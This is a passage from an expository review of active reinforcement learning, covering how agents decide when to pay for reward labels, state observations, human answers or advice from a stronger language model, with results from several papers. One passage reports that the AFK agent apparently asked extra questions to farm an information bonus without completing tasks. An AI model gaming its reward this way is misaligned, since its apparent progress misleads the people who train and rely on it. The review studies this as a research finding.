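The important labels are more likely the ones on the squares next to the goal, where the last move earns the point. If there are two such squares, choosing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of states at random would include at least one of them with probability 19%, 51%, 75%, 91% or 99%. The average returns from random choice were close to these probabilities, at 0.26, 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99. The recorded agent would cross these squares only at the end of a successful episode, so a strategy based on visit frequency would easily miss them.

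The researchers also tested strategies that could train a policy on a trial set of labels and measure its true average return. Trying every set is impractical, because choosing 25 of 50 states to label gives about 126 trillion sets, which would take more than 100,000 years to test at 2,000 per minute. A greedy strategy that adds the most helpful state at each step needs only about 950 trials, and it came close to the best possible choice. An evolutionary search with a small number of trials did about as well as the guided strategy, which needs no trials.

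These results show that a small set of labels can be enough, but they don't give an agent a practical way to find that set. Measuring a policy's true return could mean deploying it, which may well take more resources than labelling more states. The final tests also used the same environment and rewards, with records from only slightly different behaviour, so the greedy strategy had already learned which states mattered there.

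Chaudhari and colleagues found three common patterns in the best sets of labels. The sets included states along the best paths, often starting with the goal. In environments where moves sometimes go wrong, such as the tree, where the agent goes the wrong way 15% of the time, they also included nearby states that help the agent get back to those paths. Traps and other hazards were also among the first states to get labels, partly because the learner assigns zero reward to unlabelled states and so treats an unlabelled trap as harmless. A more cautious learner might avoid the trap without a label.

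The study is fairly good evidence that an agent can choose useful rewards to ask about without an explicit transition model. With half the states labelled, the guided strategy that followed the learned policy reached more than 90% of the best possible return in both the graph and the tree. But the strategies still use information about transitions. The guided strategy counts which states led to a promising one, and its second version requires information about where the learned policy goes.

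No strategy worked well in every environment, so a designer would have to know something about the environment to choose one. The researchers didn't test a strategy that builds a full model from the same records, so it is unclear how much worse the simpler strategies perform without a full model.

### How few queries can be enough

An agent can explore without seeing any rewards and ask about them afterwards. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a limit on how many questions it then needs. Their agent first explores to learn the transitions, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and actions. It then picks some of the moves it has recorded and asks a person whether each was good or bad. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

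number of queries ≤ H × d² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures how complicated the rewards can be. If the rewards depend on a weighted sum of known features, d is roughly the number of features. Δ measures how reliable the answers are. It is 0.3 for a person who is right at least 80% of the time and 0.1 for one who is right only 60% of the time. Lowering Δ from 0.3 to 0.1 makes the limit nine times larger.

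The limit on questions doesn't depend on how complicated the transitions are or how close to optimal the policy has to be, though a better policy does take more exploration. Standard algorithms, which receive a reward at every step, need a number of rewards that grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. Kong and Yang's agent avoids this because every true reward is either 0 or 1. Once its estimate of the chance that a person would call a move good is accurate enough, it can round that estimate to the right reward and stop asking about that move.

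In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best return, while an agent that didn't choose its queries needed about 200. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment.

The result depends on moves sharing features. If every combination of state and action had its own unrelated reward, d would equal the number of combinations, and the limit would exceed the number of queries needed to ask about each one separately. The agent also has to know in advance what kind of function relates the features to the person's answers.

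Kong and Yang's agent queries the move on which two reward models that agree on the earlier queries could disagree most. It continues until it can predict the reward for every recorded move, whether or not that reward affects its choice of policy. In a corridor whose forced moves had their own features, it would ask about those moves too. It selects all its questions before it gets any answers, which is convenient for the person but prevents it from dropping questions that an early answer has made irrelevant. It can still reuse its exploration for a new task and ask only about the new rewards.

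### Asking while acting

Kong and Yang's agent finishes asking before it settles on a policy. An assistant that is already at work can instead wait to see whether it needs to ask a question. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Rohin Shah and co-authors presented at NeurIPS in 2020, compares these two approaches. In reward learning, a system first learns what a person wants and then acts on it. In assistance, the system plans its questions and actions together, so it can skip questions about preferences that don't affect what it will do.

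Suppose an assistant is buying strawberries, and there is a 10% chance that the shop has none. It would then have to choose between raspberries and blueberries. The person's favourite is worth 2 points more than the other, but the assistant has no idea which one is the favourite, so the answer would be worth 1 point at an empty shelf. Asking takes away c = 0.5 points. The assistant shouldn't ask before it leaves home, because the answer is worth only 0.1 points on average at that stage. If it asks only when it finds the shelf empty, it gains 0.5 points one time in ten, or 0.05 on average.

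Waiting to ask saves more points when more things might go wrong. If there are 20 unrelated problems of this kind, asking about all of them in advance loses 10 points for the queries and gains 2. Asking about each one only when it arises gains the same 2 points and loses an average of 1. But this works only if the person can answer while the assistant is in the shop. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask in advance or guess.

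*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to an assistant that learns about a person's preferences and biases while advising them. The assistant can therefore reduce the uncertainty that affects its own decisions.

The difficulty is again computation. Researchers call this kind of problem an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that the assistant can't observe. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero* that these games had been studied only in simple settings, partly because the assistant must solve intractable decision problems under uncertainty. The assistant has to plan for what it might learn later, as BAMCP++ does.

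Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues describe their algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* as the first provably efficient ones for assistance games that repeat many times. Their assistant learns by watching what the person does, so the efficiency guarantee doesn't cover when to interrupt with a question.

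## What if the agent must also learn the dynamics or pay to see the state?

The agents that Krueger and colleagues tested knew where every move led before they asked about any reward. An agent in a new environment has to learn this, and the accuracy of its transition model limits how well it can estimate the value of a reward query. In active reinforcement learning, it observes transitions without a penalty, so it can delay its queries until it has learned where moves lead. In other problems, observing where a move led also carries a penalty, and the agent has to choose what to learn about the dynamics and how often to check its state.

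### Learning the map first

Suppose a robot starts each walk in front of two doors. Each door opens into a passage that earns a point with some unknown probability, and the robot has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about that probability. The robot also thinks there is an even chance that both doors open into the same passage. If they do, its choice of door doesn't affect the reward, so a query about the reward is useless. If the passages are separate, one query is worth 0.125 points for each later walk, as in the drug trial.

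A robot that queries on its first walk loses 0.5 points for an answer with only an even chance of being useful. With 20 later walks, its expected net gain is 0.75 points. It could instead go through the left door without querying, try the right door on the next walk, and query only if it finds itself in a new passage. It then has 19 walks left to use the answer, but half the time it doesn't need to query, so its expected net gain is about 0.94 points.

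Waiting loses about 0.06 points on average and saves 0.25. The saving is larger if there are more rewards behind the doors. With four moves to query in each passage, waiting would save an average of 1 point on queries. But a robot that needs only one query and is more than 80% sure that the passages are separate should ask immediately, because the map is unlikely to change the robot's decision to ask.

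### How a wrong model hides a useful query

Now suppose the robot can take a known route worth 2 points or try a door that sometimes sticks. The room behind the door earns either 0 or 6 points on every visit, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. If the door stays shut, the robot earns nothing on that walk. The door actually opens half the time. If the room earns 6, trying the door is worth 3 points per walk, 1 more than the known route. The robot gives this a one-in-two chance, so learning the room's reward is worth 0.5 points per later walk.

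The door sticks on all of the robot's first three tries one time in eight. When that happens, a robot that uses the observed frequency as its model puts the chance of the door opening at zero. Under this model no policy ever reaches the room, so the room's reward can't matter. A robot that starts its counts of successes and failures at one each would put the chance at one in five. But even a room worth 6 points would then make the door worth only 1.2 points per try, so the query still looks worthless, as it does for any estimate below one third.

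The mistake can also last, because a robot that expects no benefit from trying the door stops collecting the evidence that would correct its model.

It can avoid this by planning with its full belief about the door instead of a single estimate, as a planner over future beliefs does. After three failures, the second robot still assigns about a 20% chance to the door opening more than a third of the time. Learning only the room's reward is worth nothing, learning only the door's rate is worth about 0.002 points per walk, and learning both is worth about 0.08. With 1,000 walks left, learning both is worth 79 points, which would justify quite a few more tries at a loss of 2 points each.

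Optimism about the door would keep the robot trying, possibly forever. Ortner (2008), in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, gives an example in which an optimistic agent makes no progress because no number of failed attempts can prove that a transition's probability is zero.

### Testing the transitions that matter most

The door is worth testing because a small error about it could change the robot's best policy. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method on this idea. An expert gives the agent a complete but possibly inaccurate model, and the agent works out which parts are worth testing. In their example of a surveillance helicopter, the chance of getting a good photograph from a given angle matters a great deal. Whether the helicopter crashes 90% or 95% of the time when it flies close to the ground hardly matters,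 since it should stay away from the ground in either case.

For each action, the method estimates how far the transition probabilities would have to move before the expert's best policy stopped being the best:

1. Find the best policy under the expert's model.
2. Replace the action's transitions with an extreme case, in which it always leads to the same next state, and find the best policy there.
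3. Approximate with straight lines how the returns of the two policies change with the action's probabilities. Find the point closest to the expert's model where the returns are equal.
4. Find the best policy at that point. If it differs from the expert's, repeat step 3 with this new rival.
5. Record the distance from the expert's model to the final point. Repeat from each extreme case and keep the smallest distance.

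Suppose the expert says that the sticking door opens 20% of the time and that the room earns 6 points. The known route is worth 2 points, while trying the door is worth 6 times its chance of opening. The two options are equal when that chance is one third, so the expert's estimate would have to rise by about 0.13 to change the policy. If another action's probability would have to move by 0.5 to change the policy, the agent tests the door first.

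Epshteyn and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many steps in problems where the agent can never return to an earlier state, and report that it performs well on several control and planning problems. Scherrer and Mannor (2004), in *Error reducing sampling in reinforcement learning*, had already used a sensitivity analysis to choose which experience to collect.

The expert doesn't have to say how reliable each number is, which makes the method easier to use, but reliability affects whether a number is worth testing. If an engineer has timed the door thousands of times, a distance of 0.13 is no reason to test it again. The distance also doesn't measure how many points the agent would lose by following the wrong policy.

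Another problem is that the method changes one action at a time. Suppose the room lies behind two doors, each of which opens 40% of the time according to the expert. If one door's rate stayed at 40%, the other's would have to rise to 83% to make the room worth trying, a distance of 0.43, so neither door looks urgent. But if both rates were 58%, only 0.18 higher, the room would already be as good as the known route.

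### Asking what the best trajectory looks like

An agent can also query a simulator about the dynamics, but the answers may be slow. In research on nuclear fusion, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take up to an hour. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study how to learn a good policy from as few simulator queries as possible when the rewards are known.

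Their algorithm, BARL, asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the optimal trajectory, the sequence of states that the best policy would pass through. If D is the data collected so far, s′ is the next state and τ* is the optimal trajectory, the score for asking about action a in state s is

score(s, a) = H[s′ | s, a, D] − average over τ* of H[s′ | s, a, τ*, D]

As before, H measures uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the agent is about where the action leads, and the second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the optimal trajectory. The score is high when the agent is unsure about a transition and knowing the optimal trajectory would resolve that uncertainty.

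To calculate the score, BARL draws several possible transition models from its belief and plans the best trajectory in each. It treats each trajectory as extra data and works out how much that data would reduce its uncertainty about the answer to each candidate question. It asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief and starts again.

Mehta and colleagues use the trajectory because a full policy specifies actions for states the agent will never visit. An agent that tried to learn the whole policy would waste questions on those states.

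BARL was tested on five simulated control problems. The table shows the median number of observed transitions each method needed to do as well as a planner with the true dynamics.

| Problem | BARL | Same model, ordinary episodes | Same model, most uncertain transition | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path between lava pools | 11 | 41 | 41 | Not solved |
| Pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 | 6,000 |
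| Cart and pole | 91 | 161 | 121 | 18,000 |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | 36 | Not solved | 6,000 |
| Robot arm | 251 | 751 | Not solved | 13,000 |

The comparison with the fourth column is the fairest test of BARL's questions, because both methods could ask about any state and used the same kind of model, a Gaussian process, which predicts smooth functions and estimates how uncertain its predictions are. BARL needed fewer questions on the first three problems, and only BARL solved the others. On the robot arm, BARL's model was much worse than the other method's at predicting random transitions but much better at predicting the ones its planner used.

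BARL's advantage over model-free methods is much larger, but most of it comes from the model. The planner that collected data in ordinary episodes, without choosing its questions, needed far fewer transitions than any model-free method. BARL improved on this planner by a factor of about two to four on four problems and did worse on the plasma problem. Each figure comes from only five runs.

BARL is slow because it has to plan in many sampled worlds before each question. Its score also measures uncertainty rather than decision value. Suppose every route starts with a forced passage that may run over red or blue tiles. Learning the color would reveal one bit about the optimal trajectory, so BARL could ask about it, even though the answer wouldn't change the agent's choices.

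### Replacing measurements with a learned guess

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, study an agent that always sees its rewards but pays c to see its next state. If it doesn't pay, it may not know what state it is in, like a robot that moves without looking. This setup reverses active reinforcement learning, in which the agent always sees its state but pays to see its rewards.

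The Amrl-Q algorithm keeps two Q-values for each move, one with a measurement and one without. When it measures the result of a move, it adds that result to a count of where the move has led. When it doesn't measure, it draws a guess from these counts and proceeds as if the guess were correct. It updates the Q-values by ordinary Q-learning, subtracting c from the reward whenever it measures.

Amrl-Q uses ordinary Q-learning's tendency to drive an agent away from queries. It starts the Q-values for measuring slightly higher, typically at 0.1 instead of 0, so the agent measures at first and fills in its table of counts. As the agent learns, the Q-values for measuring fall below those for not measuring, and it relies more on its guesses of the state.

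On a chain of 11 states where moves always worked, the agent stopped measuring within 30 episodes. It learned about as fast as an ordinary Q-learner that measured the state at every step, and it earned more reward after subtracting measurement costs. The 2021 conference version reports that Amrl-Q also beat POMCP, a tree-search planner for problems with hidden states.

The savings were smaller elsewhere. In Taxi, a simulated city where an agent picks up and drops off passengers, the agent averaged 12.1 measurements over 15.3 steps, while Q-learning averaged 14.8 steps and measured at every step. With c = 0.01, taking fewer measurements saved the agent less than 0.03 points per trip, but its longer route lost about 0.5 points because each extra step loses 1 point. On these averages, measuring at every step would have been better.

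The main weakness is that the starting values, rather than the accuracy of the agent's guesses, determine when it stops measuring. In a version of the chain where moves sometimes went the wrong way, an agent with a starting value of 0.005 relied on its guesses too early. It lost track of its position, credited rewards to the wrong states, and took more steps and more measurements than an agent that started at 0.01. On a slippery frozen lake, Bellinger and colleagues had to raise the starting value to 10, and the agent began to measure less only after about 1,000 episodes.

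They expect a rule based on the model's confidence to work better. The rule would also have to allow for chance, since even an agent with an accurate table may need to look before an important turn.

### Measurements that do harm later

The value of looking before a decision depends on how much the best action varies with the state. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this that also includes any harm the measurement does. Let b be the agent's belief about the hidden state u. V₀ is the expected future reward if the agent doesn't measure, and V₁ is the same quantity if it does. Then

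gain from measuring = E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

The first part is the measurement's effect on later states, and that effect may be harmful. The second part is the familiar value of information, which can't be negative.

In the digital health example, suppose a nudge to exercise gains 3 points if the user is committed and loses 1 if not. If the program assigns equal probability to each, a nudge gains an average of 1 point. With a survey, it would nudge only committed users and gain an average of 1.5, so the answer is worth 0.5. If annoyance from the survey loses 0.3 points later, the program should still send it. But if the program already assigns a 90% probability to the user being committed, the answer is worth only 0.1, so it should nudge without asking.

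Gao and colleagues tested a program that learns when to send surveys in 42 simulated environments, each built from one participant's data in an exercise study. When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best, and their program came close. When surveys did some harm and the effect of a nudge depended strongly enough on commitment, their program did significantly better than sending surveys every day or never sending them. If commitment hardly affected whether a nudge helped, never sending surveys was better, because the program lost reward while learning that they were not worthwhile.

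The program could also use a free signal, the number of times a user exercised without being prompted. When the researchers made this signal uninformative, the program that never asked did much worse, so a good free signal can replace many queries.

Gao and colleagues' program uses a model to estimate the user's hidden state, then learns the values of surveys and nudges with a model-free method. They chose this combination to make the program less vulnerable to errors in the model.

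### When observations depend on the action

A measurement may also fail, or come only as a side effect of another action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, each action a has a probability β(a) of revealing the next state. If the state is revealed, the agent also sees the total reward it has earned since the last observation. Similarly, a doctor may have to choose between an invasive test that gives a clear result and a safer one that reveals less.

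Between observations, the agent knows only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. Nothing new can arrive until the next observation, so it loses nothing by choosing a whole sequence of actions in advance and following it until then. The value of a sequence is

value = expected reward before the next observation + expected value of the state it reveals

with later rewards discounted. If a robot's usual step reveals its position 20% of the time, it will take five steps on average before it sees where it is. A slower step that reveals its position half the time would cut this to two. The slower step is worth using if the robot can make good enough use of the earlier information.

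The paper gives a learning algorithm for problems where known features determine the rewards and transitions. With d features and K episodes, its regret grows as √(K × d³), ignoring logarithms and the discount factor. This matches the known rate for the same kind of problem with every state visible. But regret here is measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation. That policy may earn far less reward than an agent that always sees the state, so the result doesn't mean missing observations do little harm.

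### When some rewards can never be seen

Rewards may also be visible only in certain circumstances. A monitored Markov decision process models this by adding a monitor to the environment, such as a camera that the agent can switch on or off. The monitor has its own states and actions, and its state determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. It can also have its own rewards, such as a penalty for every step with the camera on, which count toward the agent's return along with the environment's rewards. Active reinforcement learning is the simplest case of a monitored Markov decision process.

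In the hardest case, a reward never becomes visible. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example in which the agent has three choices. Going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which.

The agent looks for the best policy under the algorithm's worst-case assumption about unseen rewards, so it takes the gold even if the treasure is really on the left. This caution comes from the choice of goal, not from maximizing expected reward. An agent with good reason to believe the treasure was there might do better to go left.

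Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends a method that Strehl and Littman (2008) analysed for ordinary problems in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. The older method adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward for each move, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that move and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent then plans as if the inflated rewards were real, which leads it to try moves it knows little about.

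The new algorithm makes three changes. The first is to use separate bonuses for the different things the agent has to learn:

planning reward = estimated environment reward + estimated monitor reward + βₑ/√Nₑ + βₘ/√Nₘ + β/√N

Nₑ is the number of times the agent has seen the environment's reward for a move, Nₘ is the number of times it has tried a monitor action in a given monitor state, and N counts each combination of a move and a monitor action. Suppose the agent has made a move 100 times with the camera on but has seen its reward only four times. The bonus for the unknown reward is βₑ/2, while the bonus for the unknown transitions is β/10. If the agent used the count of 100 for both bonuses, it would treat the reward as well known after seeing it only four times.

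The second change is the worst-case assumption. Until the agent has seen a move's reward, the algorithm replaces the estimated environment reward and its bonus with the lowest possible reward.

The third change is to set aside some episodes for trying to see new rewards, so that this caution doesn't keep the agent away from them. In these episodes, the agent ignores the task and plans with a different reward. For a combination of move and monitor setting that it has tried N times without ever seeing the move's reward, the main part is

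1 − e^(−k/N)

where k is an adjustable constant. This is an upper estimate of the chance that the reward will be visible on the next try. With k = 3, it is 0.63 after 3 failures, 0.10 after 30 and 0.01 after 300, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that may be impossible to see. A smaller bonus also favours combinations it has rarely tried.

These observing episodes become less frequent over time. In the experiments, their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base-2 logarithm, the agent would observe in about 10 of its first 1,000 episodes and about 20 of its first million.

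### How Monitored MBIE-EB performed

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, with Directed-E², the learner from *Beyond Optimism* that predicts its visits and seeks out the moves it has tried least. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

One test used a grid with a small prize worth 0.1 points, a treasure worth 1, and a snake worth −10. Other squares also carried a 10-point penalty, but the agent could never observe it. The agent could turn on the monitor with a button and lost 0.2 points for every step the monitor stayed on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the unseen penalties, switch off the monitor and go straight to the treasure. It did so even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, although learning took much longer.

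Directed-E² kept visiting the squares with invisible penalties because it starts with random reward estimates and can't correct them there. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn to avoid these squares if its estimates started low, so part of its failure comes from its starting values. Those values don't explain why it also did much worse than Monitored MBIE-EB on River Swim, a task where the agent has to swim against a current and every reward is visible. Monitored MBIE-EB did better there because it explored more efficiently.

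The agent learned faster still when it knew how the monitor worked. With the 5% monitor, an agent that started with a correct model of it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the best cautious policy, because it could plan how to make rewards visible without first experimenting with the button. An engineer who installed the sensors could often supply such a model.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy that is noticeably worse than the best cautious one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ is 5%, the limit is 20 times larger than if ρ were 100%. They show in a simpler problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

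In practice, the bonuses and the frequency of observing episodes were tuned by hand for each environment. The algorithm also relies on counting visits, so it needs a set of states small enough for the agent to revisit. It has a transition model but doesn't use it to check whether learning a reward could change its policy. In a corridor, the agent would therefore use observing episodes to look at the rewards for the forced moves as well as those at the fork.

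## Can training by reward teach an agent to ask useful questions?

Ordinary training by reward can teach an agent to ask questions if the agent remembers the answers and trains on many tasks with different answers. Memory matters because it makes asking lead to a different state. Without this memory, a Q-learner that treats a query as an ordinary action learns to avoid it, because the next state is the same whether or not it asked.

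### What memory changes

Suppose a robot faces two doors, one worth 5 points and the other 2, and the better door changes at random from one task to the next. Each task has two steps. In the first, the robot can give up c = 1 point to hear which door is better, or stay quiet. In the second, it opens a door.

A Q-learner without memory keeps one Q-value for each door. Over many tasks, both values settle at around 3.5, whatever answers the robot has heard. A robot that remembers the answer has separate Q-values for "told left" and "told right", and in each case one door is always worth 5.

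| Robot | Value of asking | Value of staying quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 3.5 |
| With memory | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

Both robots use the same update rule. Asking lowers the score of the robot without memory by the full query penalty, but raises the score of the robot with memory by half a point.

The idea comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In 2016, *RL²*, by Yan Duan and colleagues, and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Jane Wang and colleagues, both did this with neural networks that carry a memory from step to step. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights across tasks, and the network learns quickly within each task by updating its memory.

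The robot can learn to ask well only if the penalty for asking, c, is subtracted from its return during training. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to avoid useless questions. At c = 2, asking would be worth only 3 points, so the robot would learn not to ask. What it learns also depends on the value of c used in training. If c rose from 1 to 2 afterward, the robot would keep asking, unless it had trained with different values of c and could see the current one.

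The tasks also have to vary enough that the robot needs the answer. If the right door were better in nine tasks out of ten, always opening it would earn 4.7 points on average, compared with 4 for asking. The robot would be right to stop asking, even though it would sometimes open the wrong door.

The hardest condition to meet is that credit for a good outcome must reach the question. If the robot follows the answer with probability p, asking earns 5p + 2(1 − p) − 1 = 1 + 3p points, which exceeds the 3.5 it earns without asking only if p is above five sixths. At the start of training, the robot opens doors at random after asking and earns 2.5, so it may stop asking before it learns what the answers mean. Schulze and Evans found a similar circular problem in BAMCP, whose simulated agents didn't use the answers they asked for.

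### An oracle full of irrelevant facts

*Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents could learn to question an oracle that answers anything it has a fact about. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent has to find Mary's toy. It must ask what her toy is and which box holds it, and opening the wrong box ends the game. The oracle also answers irrelevant questions, such as what Tim's toy is. Names, colours and positions change every episode, so the agent can't memorize the solution. Each question combines a question word, an adjective and a noun, and uses up a step but carries no other penalty.

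The researchers first added these questions to a standard agent's list of actions and trained it by reward, but it ended up never asking them. They think that the extra actions made useful experience rarer and that the agent had nothing to help it benefit from the answers.

Their own agent, AFK, has three additions:

- A notebook groups facts that share words. The agent reads only the group that contains its instructions, so a fact about Tim's toy normally stays out of view.
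- A pointer limits the adjectives and nouns in its questions to words from that group.
- A bonus rewards each answer that adds a new fact to the group, so the agent gets credit for a question long before it finishes the task.

The table shows success rates in the grid worlds and in a text-based cooking game, where the agent has to ask how to cut each ingredient.

| Task | Agent that can't ask | Agent that can ask, plain training | AFK |
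|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object in a box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Avoid dangerous tiles | 68.3% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Both of these together | 0% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Cook with one cut ingredient | 24.6% | 22.9% | 43.5% |
| Cook with two cut ingredients | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing any one of the three additions brought the agent back to about 50% on the box task. Across five grid tasks, the average success rate fell from 99.8% to 87.9% without the pointer, 76.4% without the notebook and 74.1% without the bonus.

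AFK's designers therefore largely determined what counted as relevant, by defining a relevant fact as one connected to the instructions by shared words. This worked well in the simpler grid worlds, where about 80% of AFK's questions were useful on a task that combined finding a boxed object with opening a locked door. But a fact can share words with the instructions without affecting what the agent should do. On the hardest cooking task, AFK's training reward rose even though it never completed a meal, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it was asking extra questions to collect the bonus. AFK also failed almost completely on grid tasks that combined three or four of the basic ones.

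### Learning when to consult a stronger model

An agent has less to learn if it only has to decide when to ask. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) train a controller, ARIA, to decide when a cheap language model should consult an expensive one. The cheap model does the work. At set points, such as before the cheap model submits its result, ARIA can call the expensive model, which reads the whole record so far and recommends what to do next.

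ARIA sees only a rough description of the situation, consisting of the stage of progress (one of four), the kind of evidence (no output yet, clean output or an error) and whether the advisor has already been consulted. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. For each one, a table stores a value for consulting and a value for staying silent.

The controller learns these values by averaging what happened afterwards:

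return = 1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0, minus a penalty for each consultation from that point on

Each consultation is credited directly from the final result. The table doesn't record what the advisor said, but the advice stays in the cheap model's context, where it can affect every later action. For software tasks, the penalty was about 0.03, so a consultation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

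Sowietzki and colleagues trained ARIA separately on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench (varied command-line work), and τ²-bench (customer-service conversations). Each time, they used roughly 150 to 160 practice runs and tested ARIA on other tasks from the same benchmark. The table shows average success rates and total model costs. The last four methods could consult the advisor up to four times per task.

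| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Expensive model alone | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |
| Consult at random | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| Consult at every opportunity | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| Fixed rule: start, end and stalls | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
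| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |

On SWE-bench, the most informative comparison is with random consulting. ARIA consulted 2.8 times per task and the random rule 2.5 times, but ARIA solved 20 percentage points more of the tasks, which is good evidence that it had learned something about when to consult. The Terminal-Bench results are much less clear, because ARIA only tied with the fixed rule and its results varied by about 5 points between runs.

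An agent that always consults does badly on SWE-bench, partly because it uses up its four consultations early. With a limit of ten, it solved 54.7% of the tasks, more than ARIA, but it consulted nearly twice as often and cost more overall.

ARIA also responded to the size of the query penalty. The researchers recalculated the SWE-bench table from the same practice runs with a penalty five times as large. Consultations fell from 2.8 to 1.6 per task, and success fell from 48.0% to 29.3%.

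Random choices in the practice runs made it possible to estimate the effect of advice in particular situations. When the cheap model had received no advice and was about to deliver clean-looking SWE-bench work, consulting raised its chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points. The estimate is very rough, with an interval from 15 to 85 points, but it supports ARIA's tendency to consult just before delivery.

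The cheap model often failed to use the advice. In 58% of ARIA's failures on SWE-bench, the main cause was that the cheap model ignored information it had been given. A controller that learns only when to ask can't fix this, because even a well-timed question doesn't help if the cheap model ignores the answer.

### Clinical questions at 0.03 each

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model that has to choose what to ask as well as when to stop. In their main task, a simulated patient has chest or abdominal pain. The agent can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, and then chooses among five actions, ranging from routine care to emergency treatment. Its reward is

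reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The simulator is simple enough that the researchers can calculate the best possible strategy exactly, which is rare in work on language models. This strategy continues only while some question is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03, so it asks an average of 3.8 questions per case on the test patients.

During training, the model attempts each case eight times, and the attempts that earn more than the group's average become more likely. With a reward based only on the outcome, every question in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even the useless ones. Murphy and Saenz therefore tried adding an immediate reward for each question, proportional to how much the answer reduced uncertainty about the severity of the patient's condition. They also tried a method based on DREAM, a 2021 meta-learning method,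 which trains the model separately to gather information and to act on it.

Every version was tested without the extra rewards. The last column shows the share of moderately severe cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 points of the best strategy.

| Training | Average reward | Questions per case | Moderate cases with a near-optimal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
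| Outcome only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome plus credit for each question | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Asking and acting trained separately | 0.304 | 5.0 | 74% |

Training on outcomes alone increased the average reward but moved the agent further from the best number of questions. The agent learned to ask fewer questions because this saves points immediately, whereas learning to use a fourth answer takes many successful examples. Giving credit for each question worked better, although the range of results across its three training runs overlapped with that for outcome-only training. Separate training led the agent to ask too many questions, especially about patients with nothing seriously wrong, and Murphy and Saenz ran it only once.

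The test included 60 patients, of whom only two were high-risk, so it can't establish how any of these methods affects emergencies.

In a second task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, the extra credit strongly affects how much the agent asks. A useful question in this task reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 nats. If the weight on the credit is 0.1, the agent receives 0.033 points for such a question and loses 0.03 for asking it, a net gain of about 0.003 points even if the answer doesn't change the dose. The second column of the table gives this difference for each weight.

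| Weight on credit | Credit minus query cost, per useful question | Questions per case | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The agent asked far more questions once the credit covered the query cost. At a weight of 0.1, it came close to the best strategy's 3.0 questions per case but earned less than an agent that asked only one or two questions. It had learned roughly how many questions to ask, but not to make enough use of the answers. Each row comes from a single training run. Asking could also add little in this task, because the best strategy gains only 0.075 points over always giving the same treatment.

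Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that an answer can reduce uncertainty without changing the treatment, and suggest rewarding questions for how much they improve the decision instead.

In a third task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, the model first learned to ask carefully by imitating good examples. Training by outcome then cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case. Its average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Seven of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so this loss lowered the overall average by only about 0.02, while asking fewer questions raised it by 0.045. Training by average reward gives rare cases little weight unless mistakes on them carry large penalties.

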